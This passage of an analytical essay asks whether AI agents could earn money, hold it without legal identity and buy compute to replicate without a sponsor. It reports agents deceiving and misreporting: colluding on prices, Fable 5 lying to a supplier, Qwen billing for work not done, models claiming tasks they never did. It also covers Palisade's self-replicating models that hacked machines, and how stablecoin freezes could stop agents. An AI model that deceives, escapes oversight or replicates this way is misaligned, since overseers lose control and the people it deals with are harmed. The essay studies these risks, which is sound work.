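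Other omissions make the index too pessimistic. It leaves out back-end programming because judges could not easily check it on the testing platform, even though programming is what agents do best. Its agents get no client feedback, although a round of revisions might fix work that narrowly failed. They also have to attempt every job, whereas a freelancer can specialise. An agent that took only the kinds of job it usually completes could have a far higher success rate than 15.8%, though it would still have to find enough of those jobs.

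### Running a business

In several experiments, agents have also had to find customers, or at least deal with them. In the best known, described in Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic and Andon Labs, a firm that tests AI systems, let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The agent set prices, looked for suppliers and talked to customers, and it lost money. Staff persuaded it to sell tungsten cubes well below cost. At one point it also claimed to be a human in a blue blazer.

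The second phase went better. Anthropic reported in December 2025 that the business had largely stopped having weeks at a loss and had expanded to New York and London. Newer models helped, and so did better procedures. The agent could now always see what it had paid for an item, and its instructions required it to research prices and delivery times before quoting them. A second agent, which acted as chief executive, was less useful. It approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them, and the two agents sometimes exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence" through the night.

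Most of the remaining failures were errors of judgement. An employee stopped the agents from signing a contract that fixed the price of onions months ahead, which American law forbids. After a report of shoplifting, the shopkeeper offered someone a security job at $10 an hour, less than California's minimum wage.

By June 2026, Lukas Petersson, co-founder of Andon Labs, doubted that humans could run the vending machine much better. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, reports that Andon Labs had moved on to a café in Sweden and a shop in San Francisco. Petersson also said that agents do best in simple businesses. In a trial with about 25 journalists, one of his agents lost track of orders, recorded purchases it had not made, and then rushed to buy everything the night before the deadline.

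Project Vend is good evidence that an agent can handle routine trade, but weak evidence that it can break even, because the shop's sponsor gave it a lot of help. People stocked the shelves and delivered the goods, the customers worked in the building, and the agent could not pay for anything without a human. Sales were also small. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) puts total sales across seven machines at a little over $14,000, before any costs. One strong agent running day and night at $13 an hour would spend that much on inference in about six weeks.

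Andon Labs also runs a simulation, Vending-Bench, in which an agent starts with $500 and manages a vending machine for a year. It orders stock, sets prices and negotiates with suppliers, some of whom try to cheat it. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* explains that the score is the money left at the end, averaged over five runs. *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence* reports that the simulation charges the agent $100 per million output tokens for inference, and lists Claude Sonnet 4.6 in first place with $7,204. Andon Labs thinks a strong human strategy could make about $63,000.

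In a later version, several agents run competing machines. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 came first with an average of $11,182. The agents could email each other and began coordinating prices. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Fable 5 falsely told a supplier that a competitor had quoted a lower price, and that it formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's other simulations. Some of these profits may therefore come from conduct that would be illegal in a real market, or impossible in one with hundreds of sellers.

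Turning $500 into $11,182 in a year would be very fast growth, about four and a half doublings. But the simulation provides a machine on a busy street with customers walking past, which a new business lacks. Agents that had to start from nothing with real money have lost money.

In the most recent test, Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* from December 2026, agents think up a business and run it. According to SnipVote's *Make Me a Million-Bench* (2026), none of the 15 businesses, each given $1,000, had made a profit after 77 hours. GPT-6.2 Astra lost the least, $89 per business, by buying no advertising, but it also sold nothing. Only Claude Fable 5.2 had any revenue. Its five businesses made 11 sales totaling $698 and lost an average of $203 each. The largest loss was $503, at Same Day Funeral Programs, which made two sales.

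Bottleneck Labs, a company that runs similar experiments, gave seven models $300 and a computer each and told them to make as much money as possible in 72 hours. *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) reports that the agents earned no revenue and spent about $360 on purchases and $2,800 on inference. Qwen 3.8 billed strangers $12,431 for work it had not done, and Grok 4.5 sent so much unwanted email that one recipient complained publicly. Almost all of the agents were paused for most of the three days, one of them for over 40 hours straight.

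In an earlier trial, the company made the task easier by giving GPT-5.6 Sol an existing iPhone app with 61 users. Bottleneck Labs' *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business* reports that the agent made several sound improvements to the software. It spent most of its 24 hours looking for a way to reach customers, and ended with 66 users and no new revenue. Its cash fell from $350 to $250.50, but Bottleneck Labs puts the full loss at $447, which presumably includes inference.

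Many human founders would also have sold nothing after three days, so these tests cannot show that agents would fail over a year. They do suggest that the weak point is sales, since the agents could build a website or improve an app within hours but then had nobody to sell to. Unlike a human founder, an agent has no friends or former colleagues to approach.

### Trading

Trading avoids this problem, because an agent can always find somebody to trade with on an exchange. It also requires no premises or staff. Qu and colleagues list it among the ways an agent might support itself.

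The best-known live contest was Alpha Arena, which the start-up Nof1 held in late 2025. Six models each traded $10,000 of real money in cryptocurrency derivatives for about two and a half weeks. Alibaba's Qwen3 Max gained about 22% and DeepSeek's model about 5%, while the other four lost between 30% and 63%. On average, the models lost more than a quarter of their starting money. They could borrow to make larger bets, which magnified their losses, and some traded so often that fees took a large part of their money.

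Qwen's winning 22% return is weak evidence of skill. If an account's value typically moves by 5% a day, which is modest for trading cryptocurrency with borrowed money, luck alone would give returns over 17 days a standard deviation of about 5% × √17, or 21%. At least one of six traders with no skill would quite often do as well as Qwen.

More generally, let μ be an agent's average daily gain and σ the typical daily swing of its account. It takes about (2σ/μ)² days to distinguish its gain from luck by two standard deviations. An agent that makes 1% a week on average, with daily swings of 1%, would need around 200 days. With swings of 5%, it would need over 13 years. A contest that lasts a few weeks can therefore expose a reckless trader but is too short to identify a good one, and an agent without a sponsor might go bankrupt before it could tell whether its trading was profitable.

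Some agents have become rich in cryptocurrency without trading well. Qu and colleagues point to Truth Terminal, a chatbot with a social media account and a wallet, which the BBC described as a crypto millionaire. Its wealth came from a *meme coin*, a currency whose value depends almost entirely on how much people talk about it. Qu and colleagues say that most such agents rely on issuing these coins, which leaves them vulnerable to changes in a platform's rules. Truth Terminal shows that an agent can gain a lot of money very quickly, but it had a developer's help, and the novelty that attracted buyers would wear off if thousands of agents tried the same thing.

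### Does competition remove the margin?

An agent that meets the break-even condition today might not meet it for long. If it runs on a model that anyone can rent, competitors can rent the same model. Suppose a human freelancer charges $200 for a job, and an agent's attempt at it costs $30 and succeeds half the time. Each accepted job then costs $60 on average. The first agent to offer the service might charge $190 and keep $130. Others will then offer it for $150, then $100, until the price is close to $60 and nobody earns much.

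An agent without a sponsor would probably be among the first to drop out, because it pays the retail price for inference, including a profit for the supplier that the supplier's own agents don't pay. Running its own copy of a model would not necessarily be cheaper. Tunguz, an investor, puts the price of a B200, one of Nvidia's newer chips, at $4.50 an hour, and considers a very large model that runs on four of them and serves 300 users at once. The four chips cost $18 an hour, or 6 cents per user. An agent running the model only for itself would pay the full $18.

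An agent also competes with its potential clients, who don't need to hire it if they can rent the same model themselves. Huxiu's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026), a Chinese report on freelance platforms, says that Upwork's managers have acknowledged that AI is hurting contracts of $500 or less, because clients now do many of these small jobs themselves. The number of writing projects fell by 32%, translation by 20%, and IT and networking by 27%. The median project in the Remote Labor Index, at $200, falls in this shrinking part of the market.

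Price also matters more than it did. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) describes a study by Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of 2.26 million Upwork contracts between January 2021 and March 2026. In the kinds of work most exposed to AI, a freelancer's education, job history and ratings became about 7.8% less useful for predicting who got hired, and the hourly rate became more useful. This would help an agent, which would start with no reputation, but it also helps every other newcomer. In *Building a second-wave AI business*, the marketing writer Godin (2026) likewise warns human founders that if a business sells savings, somebody can always promise bigger ones.

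But the margin has not disappeared yet. Huxiu reports that in early 2026 Upwork had 90% more contracts for generative AI and creative production than a year before, while average pay per contract was 13% lower, so clients spent about 65% more in total. An agent's costs can also fall faster than pay. Kryukov and Petrov paid $146 to run Fable 5 through their programming tasks and $75 to run its successor, Fable 5.1. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with Upwork from November 2026, finds that projects involving AI have larger budgets and more hours. The margin probably remains because people still do most of the work, so their asking prices set the market price and anyone who can do a job for less keeps the difference. If so, the margin should shrink as agents take over more of the work.

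One reply from defenders of self-supporting agents is that an agent's costs are extremely low, since it doesn't have to pay rent or support a family. This gives it an advantage over people, but not over other agents, whose costs are just as low. Low costs may still be enough for it to survive. Companies move their agents to better-paid work when the profit on a job gets too small, and an agent that only has to cover its costs can take the jobs they leave. But such an agent has an *r* of about 1, so it does not grow.

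Working round the clock has the same weakness, because every agent can do it. More hours help only if there are orders to fill, and the agents that spent most of Bottleneck Labs' experiment paused already had more hours than they used.

A much better reply is that the agent might be more capable than any model on the market. In the example above, suppose that its attempts also cost $30 but succeed 90% of the time. Its cost per accepted job is then about $33, so it makes $27 on each one even after competition has pushed the price down to $60, its rivals' cost per accepted job. It could also do jobs that no rented model can do, competing only with people. An agent might have this advantage if it ran on a stolen, unreleased model or had improved itself.

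Such a lead might be brief. The policy analyst Dean Ball, quoted in Willison (2026), writes that the developers of the best models recover much of their training costs in the few months after release, before rivals catch up and margins shrink. An agent that started with $10,000 and doubled its money every month would have $640,000 after six months. That is a good income for one agent, but less than a hundredth of the $100 million a year at which the large scale begins. To get further, the agent would have to keep improving as fast as the leading developers, who spend billions on improvement, or use its early profits to build something that competitors could not easily copy, such as a base of loyal customers.

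Nobody has yet published the financial records that would decide between these positions. Qu and colleagues say that no comprehensive test measures both what an agent earns and what it costs to run. A useful test would give many copies of the same agent their own money, charge them the list price for every token, and let them run for at least six months without intervention or the help of a sponsor's name or contacts. If competition removes the margin, revenue per dollar of inference should fall towards a dollar as more copies enter the same market, and fall again whenever the model they run on gets cheaper for everyone. If low costs and long hours are enough, the thousandth copy should still earn a profit. A developer could be the first to find out whether only a better model can keep the margin, by entering an unreleased model in the same test and measuring how much of its earnings lead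 remains once rivals can rent it.

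## Checking whether it can hold and spend money without a legal identity

An agent that does $200 worth of work still has to collect the money. Clients normally pay freelancers through banks or payment companies, which open accounts only for legal persons, meaning human beings and organisations that can own property, sign contracts and sue. Software is not a legal person, so the agent cannot sue a client who refuses to pay, and any bank account it uses belongs to someone else.

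*The Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for a financial system built around agents, goes further and says that today's agents cannot hold or transfer value at all. This claim is fair about banks but wrong about cryptocurrency. A cryptocurrency wallet is basically a secret key (a very long random number) and a public address computed from it. The wallet's software makes a payment by using the key to sign an instruction. The computers that maintain the currency's shared ledger, or *blockchain*, check that the signature matches the address, but they cannot check who or what produced the signature.

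*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) is a survey by 25 academic and industry researchers for the Initiative for CryptoCurrencies and Contracts (IC3). It counts the ability to hold and spend money without a legal identity among the features of cryptocurrency that matter most for AI. Anyone can open an account and move money without registering, and nobody can reverse a payment.

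A program that has the key can therefore control money and pay bills with it without owning it. But if a thief copies the key and takes the money, the program has no legal claim to it. A court could also decide that the money had always belonged to the program's developer.

### What happens when software pays

Most payments between programs use stablecoins, because an agent can't plan a budget in a currency that might lose a tenth of its value overnight. The most widely used standard for these payments is x402, which the American cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase created. It is named after "402 Payment Required", a message that the web's designers included for paid pages but hardly anyone used. Allen and colleagues explain that people found it tiring to decide whether each page was worth a few cents, a decision that a program can make instantly.

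Suppose that an agent wants a weather forecast that costs one cent. Coinbase's *How x402 works* describes nine steps, which come down to six:

1. The agent asks the seller's server for the forecast.
2. The server replies with the price, the address to pay and the currencies it accepts.
3. The agent's wallet signs an authorisation for the payment, and the agent repeats its request with the authorisation attached.
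4. The server forwards the authorisation to a *facilitator*, a company that deals with the blockchain for the seller. The facilitator checks that the authorisation is valid.
5. The server prepares the forecast and asks the facilitator to complete the payment. The facilitator submits the authorisation to the blockchain, which moves one cent from the agent's address to the seller's.
6. The server sends the forecast.

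No step in an x402 payment requires anyone to ask who the buyer is. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) explains that the agent only signs the authorisation and the facilitator submits it, so the agent doesn't pay the blockchain's fee. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company that supports x402, tells developers that buyers need a wallet but no account or credentials, and that the facilitator never holds the money.

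For an agent without a sponsor, being able to pay without giving a name matters more than low fees. Defenders of machine payments usually emphasize the cost of card payments instead. According to *The Web4 Agent Economy* (2026), the payment company Stripe charges American sellers 2.9% plus 30 cents for an online card payment, so the seller of a one-cent forecast would pay about 30 cents in fees. On a $200 job the fee would be $6.10, or about 3%, which most businesses can accept.

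### How much machines actually buy

*How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports 136.7 million x402 payments between September 2025 and June 2026 on Base, the main blockchain for x402. They were worth $44.1 million in total, an average of about 32 cents each.

Ling and colleagues then traced where the money went. In 21% of the payments, the payer and the recipient were the same wallet, or the money circulated in a closed loop. Another 64% stayed within a group of linked wallets. These payments might come from someone inflating the numbers or from a company moving money between its own customers' agents, but either way they are not evidence of independent trade. The remaining 15% reached an apparent outsider.

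The sums are also small. At most $20.3 million could have been genuine, and Ling and colleagues could trace only $187,861 to a service they could name. The main catalogue of x402 services had 25,163 listings for Base, but these led to 811 different recipients. Of those, 624 had received a payment and 249 had earned at least $10.

These figures give an upper limit on how much an agent could earn by selling to other agents this way. Ling and colleagues found another $9 million of payments on Solana, a second blockchain, using a looser counting method. If all of those payments were genuine, along with every dollar on Base that was not provably fictitious, the market was worth about $38 million a year. An agent that captured all of it would still be well short of the $100 million threshold for large scale. If only payments to named services on Base are counted, the market was worth about $245,000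 a year, roughly the cost of running two strong agents day and night.

An agent can also send stablecoins directly to anyone who will take them, so it can trade outside the x402 market. That market was only about a year old when Ling and colleagues finished measuring it. But in mid-2026 an agent could not yet have become rich by trading with other agents over x402.

### Who stands behind the account

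Large companies have designed their own payment systems for agents, mostly for customers who want an agent to shop or trade for them. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), announced in September 2025, sets rules for recording what a user has allowed an agent to buy. For example, a user might ask an agent to buy running shoes for under $100 while they sleep. The user signs two digital documents, called mandates. One describes the purchase and goes to the shop, and the other sets the budget and the permitted cards and goes to the companies that handle the payment. When the agent finds a suitable pair, a final version of each mandate ties the permission to those shoes at that price.

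When an agent pays with nobody at the screen, the records still lead back to the user. Google has since handed AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets standards for logging in. Its chief technology officer, Nishant Kaushik, says the Alliance will develop AP2 alongside Mastercard's Verifiable Intent, which links a user to a cryptographic key and records what they approved. AP2 started with credit and debit cards, whose issuing banks have normally identified the cardholder. Its developers also offer a version that pays through x402, where a signature shows only that somebody with the right key gave permission, unless another company vouches for the keyholder's identity.

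An agent using Coinbase for Agents, which the exchange launched on June 11, 2026, also spends the money of a person whose identity Coinbase has checked. Riley (2026), in *Coinbase for Agents lets AI assistants trade crypto and move money*, reports that users connect an existing Coinbase account and decide how much freedom to give the agent. It can trade from the main balance or from a separate portfolio, without seeing the user's other holdings. Coinbase compares this to giving someone a gift card rather than access to a bank account, and says it monitors the agent's payments as it does other customers'. Its announcement mentions "the autonomous agent operating entirely on its own" as a future customer.

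Coinbase also offers a separate wallet for agents, which a customer opens with a code sent by email. A similar product from the rival exchange OKX, *Agentic Wallet*, also advertises sign-in by email. An email address does not prove who somebody is, so these wallets may not have a verified human behind them, but the companies can still block payments. The agent can request a payment but never has the wallet's secret keys. Coinbase keeps the keys on its own systems, enforces spending limits and blocks payments that it considers high-risk. OKX says that its keys stay inside secure hardware that even its own staff cannot access, but it still checks each transaction and blocks those that it rates as critical risks.

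On June 30, 2026, OKX added a marketplace where agents can hire each other. The Block's *OKX AI unveils marketplace for agents to find work and get paid* (2026) describes two ways to pay, an instant charge for standard services and escrow for complex work. In escrow, the system holds the buyer's money until the seller delivers, which gives a seller that cannot sue some of the protection of a contract. The company's chief executive presents the marketplace as infrastructure for autonomous software, but its head of marketing says in PYMNTS's *OKX Launches Marketplace for AI Agents to Do Business* (2026) that it is for cryptocurrency developers and people who run businesses alone, who are all potential sponsors.

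| Payment method | Who holds the key or account | Who can block a payment | Is there a verified human? |
|---|---|---|---|
| x402 from a wallet the agent made itself | The agent | The stablecoin's issuer | No |
| AP2 with a card | The user | The user, the card issuer | Yes |
| Coinbase for Agents | The user | The user, Coinbase | Yes |
| Coinbase's agent wallet | Coinbase | Coinbase, the stablecoin's issuer | Not necessarily |
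| OKX's agent wallet | OKX's secure hardware | OKX, the stablecoin's issuer | Not necessarily |

The limits on such wallets depend on keeping the agent out of its user's accounts. Circle, which issues the stablecoin USDC and offers an agent wallet, warns customers never to give an agent unrestricted access to their email, because anyone who can read the login codes sent there can change the spending rules.

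### The identity check

Everything in the table that involves a card or an exchange account starts with an identity check. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave seven leading models a simple simulated check in *RepliBench*, its 2025 set of tests of the skills needed for autonomous replication. All seven failed, though they handled cryptocurrency transactions well. AISI concluded that, without human help, agents would face significant barriers to using the traditional financial system.

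That result is now weak evidence of how skilled current models are. The models AISI tested are several generations old, and AISI expected later ones to do much better. Allen and colleagues still relied on the result when they wrote, in the August 2026 revision of their survey, that models struggled with identity verification. It is safer to assume that the best current models would do better on the same test.

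Passing the simulated check would prove less than failing it did, because the check was simple and real banks continue to watch an account after opening it. An agent that deceived a bank would have an account under a false identity, and the bank could close the account as soon as it found out. The agent would still not be a legal person, so it would have no right to demand the balance back.

### Could an agent own a company?

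Qu and colleagues report that legal systems do not treat AI software as an independent legal actor, and that courts hold developers, deployers or operators responsible for what it does. In 2025, for example, a federal judge in Florida let a product liability case over a teenager's suicide proceed against a chatbot's developers. Courts would probably take the same approach to property. The money that led the BBC to call Truth Terminal a crypto millionaire legally belongs to a person or organisation, if it belongs to anyone.

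One proposal would give agents a limited legal personality, much as the law does for companies. Qu and colleagues consider a version in which victims could sue an agent, courts could fine it, and it would have to carry insurance or put up a bond. This would not imply that agents have anything like human rights. It is meant to give courts something to act against when an agent has changed so much, or copied itself so often, that nobody can trace the harm to a particular person.

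Qu and colleagues also warn that people could use such an agent to escape blame. They would rather attach legal duties to the agent's funds, which authorities could freeze or seize, and keep its human backers liable too. But they say that nobody can disable a cryptographic wallet on the blockchain itself. A court order against the funds would therefore work only if some company could carry it out. Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 went in the opposite direction and passed laws against legal personhood for AI.

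A company might offer a way round this. The law professor Shawn Bayern has argued since the mid-2010s that existing law may let software run a company with no people in it. Many American states give the members of a limited liability company (LLC) great freedom to write its internal rules. The members could agree that the company will do whatever a program decides, and then all leave. The company would still be a legal person that could own property and sign contracts, and the program would in effect control it.

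Using an LLC with no members is clever, but it probably wouldn't work. Many states dissolve an LLC that has had no members for a certain time. Even if the company survived, a bank would normally ask which people own or control it, and the agent would have no good answer. A shell company can give the agent's money a legal owner, but the agent would still need a person to pass the bank's identity check.

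The idea seems to have remained mostly a proposal in law journals. Wyoming came closest in 2021, when it allowed *decentralised autonomous organisations* to register as LLCs. These are groups that make decisions by voting and carry them out through programs on a blockchain, and some have run systems worth billions of dollars. But they have human members, and Allen and colleagues note that trusted individuals often control the money and that many of these organisations have a council that can overturn votes.

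Ordinarily, a person owns the company and an agent runs it, which is legal and easy to set up. Andon Labs' shops already work this way. If the owner leaves the agent alone, the business might look independent from outside, but the owner can close it or take the profits at any time.

### "Unstoppable autonomous agents"

Allen and colleagues warn that cryptocurrency and AI could produce *unstoppable autonomous agents*, which nobody can shut down and might have their own wallets and social media accounts. Somebody might release one deliberately, or an agent doing ordinary work might escape and copy itself. On a normal platform, the operator can suspend a misbehaving agent or reverse a fraudulent payment. On a blockchain, no operator has the same power, payments are final, and it may be impossible to find out who controls a wallet. An agent earns a bad reputation only after it has done damage.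 Marino and Juels had already argued that access to cryptocurrency could lead to new kinds of harm from AI in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (2025).

The survey says that current models cannot yet copy themselves onto outside computers, and it treats detecting and stopping agents that do so as an open research problem. It also rejects the popular claim that a wallet makes an agent autonomous, because a wallet provides neither *intelligence autonomy* (the ability to act on its own judgement) nor *execution autonomy* (freedom from others interfering with it or switching it off). If an administrator shuts down the agent's server, its money stays in a wallet that perhaps nobody can open.

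Some of the industry's own claims also look doubtful. The Defiant's *IC3 Paper Finds Most AI Agent Platforms Show No Evidence* describes a later survey of more than 1,900 projects. Most of the platforms showed no clear evidence that their agents traded on their own, although the associated currencies were together worth over $3 billion.

So the warning is strongest about money. Regulated businesses can still interfere with an agent's money in three places, and exchanges are the most familiar. Since 2013, American rules have distinguished people who use cryptocurrency from businesses that exchange or issue it, and only the businesses count as money transmitters. Regulators therefore concentrate on the points where cryptocurrency is converted into ordinary money. An agent that earns and spends stablecoins never has to make that conversion.

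Prosecutors in the United States and the Netherlands have gone further, bringing cases against developers of Tornado Cash, a service that mixed users' cryptocurrency to hide where it came from. The American prosecutors argued that maintaining the service amounted to running a regulated business. Allen and colleagues ask who would count as the operator if an agent set up and ran such a service itself. *Where AI meets blockchain* (Wu, 2026) argues more broadly that the people who wrote cryptocurrency rules did not foresee software making transactions with no human involved.

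Stablecoin issuers have more direct power. Allen and colleagues point out that Circle and Tether, the companies behind the two best-known dollar stablecoins, can freeze tokens and do so at the request of sanctions authorities. They don't need the agent's key or cooperation. Nearly all machine payments use stablecoins of this kind, so a company can usually freeze the money an agent appears to control. Some cryptocurrencies have no issuer who can do this, but their prices fluctuate much more. A 20% fall would wipe out the profits of an agent with a 14% margin.

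A freeze also requires someone to notice the agent and connect it with an address. An agent earning $9,000 a year might never attract that attention, but one growing toward $1 billion probably would. Suppose an agent doubles its money every month, keeps it in a single wallet, and faces a 5% chance of a freeze each month. Its chance of completing the 17 doublings from $10,000 to $1 billion is 0.95¹⁷, or about 42%. If the monthly chance of a freeze is 20%, its chance of success falls to about 2%. The true monthly rate is unknown and would presumably rise with the agent's wealth.

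The remaining obstacle is that many buyers and sellers do business only through cards and bank accounts. This limits the jobs an agent can take and the things it can buy. It may also lower *h*, the share of its revenue that it can keep and spend. The Fable 5 freelancer in the earlier example had an *r* of about 1.14, so it needs an *h* of at least 1 / 1.14, or 88%, to avoid shrinking, even if none of its copies are shut down. If it has to give clients a 10% discount for paying in stablecoins and then loses 3% of the money to fees and freezes, *h* is 0.9 × 0.97, or about 87%, and the business slowly shrinks. An agent that doubled its money on every job would still grow quickly after the same losses.

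An agent could avoid most of these problems by finding one person willing to hold a bank account or a company in their own name. But that person would be the agent's sponsor and the legal owner of the money, and the agent could not sue them if they kept it.

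## Checking whether money can be turned into computing power

An agent that has earned and kept some money has to spend most of it on computing, because the agent stops when no computer is running it. It can pay a company to run a model and return the answers, or rent machines with AI chips and run its own copy of a model on them.

In the first case, the agent is a small program that keeps notes, uses tools and sends text to the company's model over the internet. The program can run on a very cheap server, so nearly all the money goes on tokens. The agent can easily start another copy by running the program again. But the company keeps the weights, receives every request and can close the account, which would stop every copy using that account.

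An agent is harder to cut off if it uses an *open-weight* model, one whose weights anyone can download. Many companies run the same open models for customers. GMI Cloud, which rents out AI chips, says that it and its rival Together AI each support more than a hundred open models. An agent that loses one supplier can therefore try another, or download the weights and run the model itself. The developer cannot withdraw a downloaded model or, as AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* points out, repair weaknesses in its safeguards.

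Open models, however, are usually less capable than the best closed ones. AISI found in 2026 that two Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on hacking tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. An agent that runs its own copy of a model therefore starts out less skilled than many of its competitors, unless somebody has stolen a newer model. It also still depends on the owner of the machines it rents, who can end the lease.

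### What a leading open model needs

The main difficulty is memory, since the chips have to hold all of a model's weights at once. Yotta Labs (2026) listed Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, as the most capable open-weight model in August 2026. It has 2.8 trillion parameters (individual weights), though it uses only 104 billion of them for any one token. *Self-Hosting Guide* (Narahari, 2026) reports that the weights take up 1.56 terabytes, even though Moonshot has compressed most of them to four bits each. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so it would take 20 of them to hold the model, with almost no room left for the text the model is processing.

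Companies usually rent out such chips in machines of eight. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from the makers of vLLM, a popular program for running models, recommends one machine with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips, or eight comparable chips from AMD, as the easiest choice for running Kimi K3. Older chips also work, but the model needs more of them. Spheron, another rental company, puts the minimum at 32 H100s in four machines. A user's report, *Kimi-K3 on 16× H200 141GB*, describes running the model on two machines of eight H200s, a version of the H100 with more memory.

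Narahari also gives requirements and prices for two smaller open models. The last column is a score that the firm Artificial Analysis calculates from many benchmarks.

| Model | Size of weights | Hardware | Cost per hour | Cost per year | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 1,561 GB | 8 B300s | $66.48 | $582,000 | 57 |
| GLM-5.2 | 756 GB | 8 H200s | $30.80 | $270,000 | 51 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 | 156 GB | 2 H200s | $7.70 | $67,000 | 50 |

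Kimi K3.1 Pro, a newer version of K3, is the same size and needs the same hardware. GMI Cloud lists H200s at $2.60 an hour, a third less than the price Narahari used, and H100s at $2.00. At those rates, running K3 would cost about $42 an hour on 16 H200s or $64 an hour on 32 H100s. Moonshot has not published a minimum number of chips, according to Northflank, but recommends 64 or more for serving customers.

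This is a bad deal for a single agent. Suppose it writes 50 tokens a second without stopping, or 180,000 an hour. Moonshot's list price is $15 per million output tokens, so the agent would pay $2.70 an hour for what it writes. Let *H* be the hourly rent of a machine and *a* the hourly price of buying one agent's tokens from a company. Renting the machine is cheaper only if the number of agents sharing it, *n*, satisfies

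*n* > *H* / *a*.

For K3, that is 66.48 / 2.70, or about 25 agents. For DeepSeek V4 Flash, whose output costs 28 cents per million tokens, it is about 150. The text that agents read also costs money, which would lower both numbers.

Renting a machine can be economical for a large enough group of copies. If a machine running K3 could serve 100 busy copies at once, each would cost 66 cents an hour. But the rent is $1,600 a day even when the copies have no work, and the agents in Bottleneck Labs' business experiment spent most of their time paused. An agent that buys tokens instead can cut its costs by staying idle.

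At the other extreme, Narahari reports that a compressed version of DeepSeek V4 Flash runs on a single RTX 4090 gaming card in a computer with plenty of ordinary memory. It generates about 11 tokens a second, or 950,000 a day. At the market price, a day's output would be worth 27 cents, which is probably less than the electricity costs. The fact that a home computer is enough supports the worry that nobody could ever get rid of such an agent completely, but it gives no reason to think the agent could get rich.

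### Testing whether agents can do it

Buying computing power also takes some skill. An agent has to find a seller, choose suitable machines, pay, install the model and keep everything running. AISI designed RepliBench, the 2025 tests that included the simulated identity check, to measure these skills. Its researchers started from the outcome, an agent that has replicated, and worked backwards to what must happen first. Engineers use a similar method, fault tree analysis, to work out how a machine could fail. This gave them four areas:

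- obtaining the model's weights;
- obtaining resources, meaning money or computing power;
- replicating onto the new computers;
- persistence, meaning keeping access to those computers and staying out of human control.

AISI divided these areas into 20 families of tasks, with 86 tasks in all. In one family, the agent has to set up a working copy of itself on another machine, and the copy then has to do the same. Where possible, AISI used simulated versions of outside services such as payment companies.

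AISI reported that the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, passed 15 of the 20 families, and 9 of the 20 on their hardest variants. But the standard for a pass was low. A model needed a better than 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. If it succeeds with probability *p* on each attempt, the condition is

1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰ > 0.5, that is, *p* > 6.7%.

An agent with a 6.7% chance of success at each of four steps, and only one attempt at each, has about a 1 in 50,000 chance of completing all four. Ten attempts at each step would raise its chance to about 50% per step, and to 0.5⁴, or about 6%, overall. Its chance of success therefore depends heavily on whether it can try again after a mistake. An agent can usually repeat a failed installation, but it may get only one chance to copy weights from a company that is guarding them.

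AISI therefore concluded only that a model that cannot do these tasks probably cannot replicate. A model that passes them all might still fail in the real world. Models also sometimes failed for reasons other than a lack of skill, such as claiming to have finished a task without doing anything, or refusing to continue after noticing that the environment was simulated.

The *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 showed much higher scores. On 11 of the 20 evaluations, the best model of early 2023 had succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by the summer of 2025 two models exceeded 60%. AISI still thought models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where they would have to complete all the steps in order without being noticed. It had no evidence of models spontaneously trying to replicate.

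Models did best at getting money and computing power, and worse at installing themselves on the new machines and keeping access to them. This suggests that the weak point in the growth loop described earlier was *s*, the share of copies that survive, more than the purchase of computing power.

AISI's blog listed no newer RepliBench results as of late October 2026, but others have tested the later steps since the original tests. Palisade Research, a non-profit, reported in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) that models copied their own weights onto new machines and that the copies then did the same, over three hops. They hacked into those machines instead of renting them. The experiment shows that copying is no longer a reliable barrier, but it did not test whether the copies could keep themselves running for months and earn enough to cover their costs.

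### Servers that buy servers

*Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* (Dogariu and Pouwelse, September 2026) tested the financial side of replication without using AI. Dogariu and Pouwelse wrote software for a rented server that distributes freely licensed videos and has its own bitcoin wallet. Every 12 hours, the server follows a fixed set of rules. If it has less than two days of rent left, it sends its remaining money to the server in the group with the most money. If it has less than 30 days left, it pays for more time. If it could pay for a new server and still have about 90 days of rent left, it rents one, installs the software there and sends it 40% of the remaining bitcoin.

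The software was real, and the parent had to install it on each new "server", which was a separate working environment. Everything outside the software was simulated. The researchers ran a private copy of the bitcoin network and an imitation of a marketplace that sells servers for bitcoin, all on one workstation. They also sped up time so that a simulated day took about 22 seconds.

In the first run, the original server received €10,000, and neither it nor its copies had any income. Within 25 simulated days there were 33 servers, about five doublings, all running on the original money. A server cost €3.27 a day, so €10,000 could pay for about 3,060 days of running one server, however the servers divided the money. With 33 servers, that was an average of 93 days each. The first one shut down on day 49 and the last on day 153. Counting only the copies on day 25 would have been misleading, because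 the population had no income and was already certain to die out.

The second run added income and lasted 510 days. The group mostly stayed between 40 and 80 servers, with 268 births and 190 deaths. But the researchers set the income at ten times the rent, partly because their test network lost about half of the payments. Even after those losses, the servers received several times their rent. The researchers also raised total income whenever the number of servers grew, so every new server automatically had customers. This setup assumed a high *r* that growth could never reduce.

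We can't infer anything about the real world from the limit of about 80 either, because it came from the workstation. The researchers suspended all income when the group reached 60 servers and restored it when the number fell below 40, and the run ended when the workstation crashed.

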